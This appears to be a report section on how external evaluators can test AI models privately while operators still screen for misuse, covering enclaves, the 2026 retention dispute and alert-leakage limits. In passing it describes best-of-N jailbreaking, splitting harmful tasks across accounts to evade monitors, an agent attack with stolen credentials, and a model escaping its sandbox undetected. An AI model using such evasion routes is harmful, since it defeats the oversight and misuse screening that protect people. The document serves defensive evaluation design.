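For some tests, the evaluator can put the tools inside the enclave. A programming task may need only a code repository, a compiler and a set of tests. A browsing task can use saved copies of a few hundred web pages. Everything then stays in encrypted memory, but the operator has to let an agent run programs of its own choosing on the machine that holds the weights. The allow-list doesn't help, because no one can review a program that the agent hasn't written yet. The agent's programs would need a separate virtual machine, with a narrow connection to the one that runs the model.

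Another option is to keep the tools on the evaluator's own computers. The enclave sends each tool request to the evaluator over an encrypted connection, and the evaluator runs the tool and returns the result the same way. This exposes the operator's weights no more than an ordinary API customer running an agent does. The host can still count and time the steps, which reveals roughly how hard each task was for the agent. If a task needs the live internet, whoever runs the websites the agent visits can see its requests, so the evaluator should block any service that belongs to the operator.

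Trask and colleagues suggest that enclaves could also make tests of dangerous abilities safer. They speculate that if a model tried to change its own weights or break out of its sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. This seems too hopeful, because an enclave's chain of measurements records each program as it loads, and a later change in memory doesn't alter the existing hash. To catch such a change, a separate program that the model couldn't tamper with would have to keep measuring the system during the test.

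## Screening for misuse when the operator cannot read the queries

A system that hides an evaluator's prompts from the operator can also hide an attacker's. Operators screen for people seeking help with cyberattacks or biological weapons by running classifiers over the text, and their staff sometimes read what the classifiers flag. An operator that can't read the queries has to screen them another way or stop screening. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly disagreed about how much text they need to keep for this screening.

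### Why operators want records

Under zero data retention (ZDR), an operator can still check each request for misuse before discarding it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks only become visible across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. A classifier that keeps no record of earlier requests can't detect this repetition. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, at least one of 300 will succeed with probability $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%.

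Attackers can also split a harmful job into parts that look innocent. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in another, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a real operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

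Evaluators do many of the same things as attackers. To test a model's safeguards, an evaluator may send hundreds of versions of one dangerous request and count how many tries it takes to get past them. A test of hacking ability may break an attack into steps. A good misuse detector should flag both, and the operator can't tell from the text alone whether an evaluator or an attacker wrote it. Even queries from a known evaluator's account could come from someone who stole its access key.

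### The 2026 dispute

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and responses for 30 days on Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and any later model it designates as "covered". The rule overrode existing ZDR agreements, including those of customers who reached Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Customers kept ZDR for older models only in workspaces (separately configured parts of an account) that could not reach a covered model, so an evaluator who tests both kinds needs two workspaces to keep ZDR for the older ones.

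By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained text. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. This seriously restricts access to most customers' text, but it gives little protection to a test of dangerous abilities, because the test's queries will probably be flagged.

In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the retention rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" but called it essential for catching attacks that span several requests. The ARC Prize Foundation was among those that refused the terms. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argued for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing why that period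 should be 30 days.

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it said would let it look for patterns across requests and still offer zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic followed on 1 September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic also promised eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 until EFS was ready, and it later extended the offer to Fable 5.2. Within three months, Anthropic had dropped its insistence on holding the data itself, although it kept the 30-day period.

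### How the two designs work

Both designs leave the stored conversations under the customer's control and have software search them for signs of misuse:

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted storage |
| Who controls the keys | The customer | The customer |
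| What reads the plaintext | The model's servers, then monitoring software that Anthropic or a cloud company runs | The model's servers, then OpenAI's automated systems |
| What the customer receives | A "Safety Case" with the type of harm, the case's status and the IDs of flagged conversations | The full alert |
| What the operator's staff receive | An alert and some monitoring metadata | The alert's category and severity |

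With EFS, the model answers the prompt, and the system then moves the conversation to the customer's storage and deletes its temporary copies. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the software occasionally runs 15-minute scans of the stored data. When it finds something suspicious, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but only the customer can open the conversation.

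A company other than the model's developer can run the scanner. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards, and the data never leaves its systems. This helps an evaluator testing Claude, because Anthropic could not obtain the questions without the cloud company's help. But Amazon and Google also develop models and could use a good test set themselves.

EFS offers customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as three separate options, so an evaluator who turns on only the first may still have Anthropic staff reading flagged prompts. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that EFS has much the same gaps as Anthropic's ZDR, including batch results and uploaded files. Customers have seven days to review a Safety Case and respond. This is a modest burden for a bank with a security team, but a small research group could spend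 the week explaining its questions if a test of weapons knowledge triggered 200 cases.

OpenAI has said less about how its system works. In *pacing our model development*, it says its systems analyse the content, discard it and keep only narrow signals about any abuse they detect. But as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a system needs access to old conversations, or a record derived from them, to recognise a pattern that builds up over weeks. Gogia adds that the difficulty is verification rather than feasibility. If OpenAI keeps derived records, a count of suspicious requests would reveal almost nothing, but a list of numbers representing each prompt's meaning could reveal a lot.

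Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. OpenAI began deploying Private Safety Processing in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for that month, but none appears to be public as of early December. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that, until the paper was published, outsiders could not check whether the system finds patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the conversations.

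### Can an external evaluator use them?

Neither company's published terms mention external evaluators. Anthropic's *Covered Models* offers the temporary ZDR to eligible organisations "for their own internal business applications". That would cover a bank that tests Claude before giving it to its staff, but probably not a benchmark maker who tests Claude to publish a score. Anthropic can also withdraw the arrangement for reasons that include misuse, so a safety test that resembles misuse could put the evaluator's access at risk.

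EFS may be easier to get, because its published description doesn't limit it to internal use. But applying doesn't guarantee access, according to Anthropic's request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers in fields such as banking, healthcare and law, and none of the organisations it names is an evaluator. OpenAI similarly says its system is for eligible enterprise and API customers.

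AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that, under the temporary terms, customers eligible for EFS have ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 through 31 December 2026. After that, Amazon will keep all their traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag.

These gaps matter less to evaluators who negotiate their own terms before a release. Before sending any private questions, an independent group that buys ordinary API access should get written confirmation that its work qualifies.

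### What customer-held storage proves

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says EFS gives customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". The comparison with zero data retention is reasonable, but neither gives complete privacy from the operator. The model's servers process every prompt in plaintext before it moves to the customer's storage, and a dishonest operator could keep a copy then.

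Customer-managed keys don't prevent the operator's machines from handling the text. Monitoring software can read a stored conversation only after something decrypts it, so a customer who controls the key can record each decryption and refuse further ones. OpenAI promises that its personnel have no copy of the keys and no access to the content, but that promise doesn't cover what its automated systems could copy while they work.

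Customer-held storage leaves the operator with no official archive that a thief could steal, a court could freeze or an engineer could add to a training set by mistake. The evaluator's own audit log would also show if the scanner read the same files 50 times. Customer-held storage therefore protects well against a careless operator, and much better than the 30-day rule did, but it's no better than a contract against a malicious one.

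### A classifier inside the enclave

An operator could instead run the misuse classifier inside the same secure enclave as the model. The classifier would process prompts and responses in encrypted memory, where it could also store earlier requests, and the enclave would send the operator only a short alert. Attestation would let the evaluator verify which software was enforcing that limit.

The operator could keep the classifier secret so that attackers can't study it. The evaluator would need to review only the gate, a small program that blocks all output except alerts on a fixed list. The classifier would also have to run for the same length of time on every query, so that its running time couldn't reveal anything about the query.

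OpenAI may be moving in this direction. On 25 November it announced a closed test of Private Inference, which uses confidential computing to hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even during processing. It belongs to the same product family as Private Safety Processing. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reports that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how Private Inference works, which customers are testing it or when it will launch. It is not yet known whether outsiders can check the attestation or whether the misuse screening also runs inside the enclave. If both are true, this would be the first commercial API to offer a frontier model on terms close to what an evaluator needs.

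Screening inside an enclave creates difficulties for the operator. Tetali, of OpenAI, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges of such systems:

- If the classifier wrongly flags an evaluator, the operator can't look at the prompts to correct the mistake, so the evaluator has to reveal them or accept the decision.
- If the classifier misses an attack, the operator has no record from which to learn what happened.
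- If the operator improves the classifier, the enclave's measurement changes, and the evaluator has to approve the new version. An evaluator should insist that the software stay fixed until the test ends.

Attacks spread over several accounts are even harder to detect. An enclave that serves one evaluator has access only to that evaluator's traffic. To connect it with other accounts, the classifier would have to pool data from many customers, so a flaw in the enclave could expose more data. EFS seems to have a similar weakness. Conversations stay in each customer's separate storage, so an attacker with credentials stolen from two companies could split the work between them.

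### How much an alert can leak

A malicious operator could write a classifier that uses its alerts as a code for the questions. How much could it send? Suppose that after each query the classifier may report one of 8 types of harm at one of 4 levels of severity, or report nothing. That makes 33 possible messages, so a test of 1,000 queries can leak at most

$$1{,}000 \times \log_2 33 \approx 5{,}044 \text{ bits}$$

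At about 2,000 bits per question, the operator could obtain the text of about two and a half questions out of 1,000. This limit holds for any classifier, as long as it can send information only through alerts.

The evaluator can lower the limit a lot by asking for fewer alerts. Suppose the gate allows no more than three in the whole test. If it sends each one immediately, the operator also learns which query caused it, and the number of possible outcomes is

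$$\sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{1000}{k} 32^k \approx 5.4 \times 10^{12}$$

which comes to about 42 bits. If the gate holds the alerts until the test is over and releases them in a fixed order, only 6,545 combinations remain, or about 13 bits. That is enough for some six characters of text. Even 100 repeated runs would leak less than one question.

A badly chosen field could still leak the queries. EFS's Safety Cases include the IDs of flagged conversations, and it isn't clear whether the metadata Anthropic receives also includes them. In an enclave, a classifier that could choose a 128-bit ID for each of 1,000 conversations could hide 128,000 bits in the IDs, enough for 64 complete questions. Numbering the conversations in the order they arrive would prevent this.

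Thirteen bits can still matter if the operator wants to learn something specific, such as whether the test includes a particular problem. An honest alert also reveals the subject of the test. This is harmless for a mathematics benchmark, which will rarely trigger the classifier anyway. An evaluator with classified questions about pathogens may not want to release even the words "biological, severe", and could ask for a single yes or no at the end instead.

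A limit this tight makes the alerts less useful to the operator, because three alerts at the end of a ten-hour test won't stop an attack in progress. The gate could pause the model automatically when the classifier finds something severe, but the pause would also be visible from outside, so it would have to count towards the limit.

### The case for letting developers see the test

Operators want to read queries to catch misuse, but developers also argue that they can improve an evaluation if they see it, as Anthropic did after METR's audit in 2023. A developer knows which instructions and tools get the best work out of its model. An evaluator who doesn't know them may make the worst mistake in safety testing, which is to conclude that a model can't do something dangerous when it can.

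Developers also need examples to fix the problems a test reveals. If a model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests, its developer knows from the score that 50 got through, but not which ones or why. When a model scores badly, its developer also has a strong motive to look for errors in the test, such as wrong answer keys or a grader that marks refusals as failures.

Governments and customers may act on an evaluator's results, but the evaluator can be careless, biased or dependent on a funder. Nobody else can repeat the test or find its mistakes without seeing the questions. An evaluator that hides its queries from the operator is asking everyone to trust it, much as the operator does when it promises not to keep queries.

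These are good arguments for somebody to see the test, but most don't require the operator to record it. A developer can give the evaluator its best instructions and tools without knowing the questions. The deeper access that Bucknall and colleagues favour would also help, but it includes access to a version of the model without safeguards, which makes the screening problem worse because operators have the most reason to monitor that version. An independent reviewer can check the questions for errors, and would have less reason than the developer to dismiss an inconvenient one. The need for examples is the hardest to meet without showing the developer some of the text.

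### Accreditation, delay and consent

Accreditation addresses the fear that an attacker will pose as an evaluator. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* mentions a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, for organisations whose legitimate security work may trigger the model's safeguards. An evaluator could pass such a check once, and the operator could then relax its screening or limit it to signs of a stolen key, such as traffic from an unexpected place.

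An operator that accredits its own evaluators can choose lenient ones. A public body or an independent association would be a better judge, if operators agreed to accept its decisions. Accreditation also identifies the evaluator's account, which makes it easier for the operator to give that account special treatment.

Delayed disclosure gives developers the questions once the questions no longer need to be secret. The evaluator can publish a cryptographic commitment to the whole set before the test and open it a year later. This suits benchmarks whose makers replace them regularly. It works less well for safety tests, because a developer shouldn't have to wait a year to learn how people can misuse its model, and some questions will still be dangerous after a year.

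The evaluator can shorten the wait by disclosing a sample. Suppose it draws 100 of its 1,000 questions at random after the test, gives them to the developer with the responses, and never uses them again. If the model got 80% right overall, the sample will contain about 20 failures to study, and the score on the sample will usually fall within 8 percentage points of the full result. The evaluator then has to write 100 new questions for the next test. This extra work seems reasonable because it lets the developer check the evaluation, though it would be a heavy burden if each question took an expert days to write.

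Letting evaluators choose which conversations to share works well for urgent findings. Under OpenAI's design, a customer can show the company relevant conversations to appeal a decision or support an investigation. An evaluator who runs 1,000 prompts and finds that three of them unlock detailed instructions for making a pathogen could share those three the same day and keep the rest private. The evaluator has to give consent after the test and for particular conversations, because blanket permission in the access agreement would let the operator log every query again.
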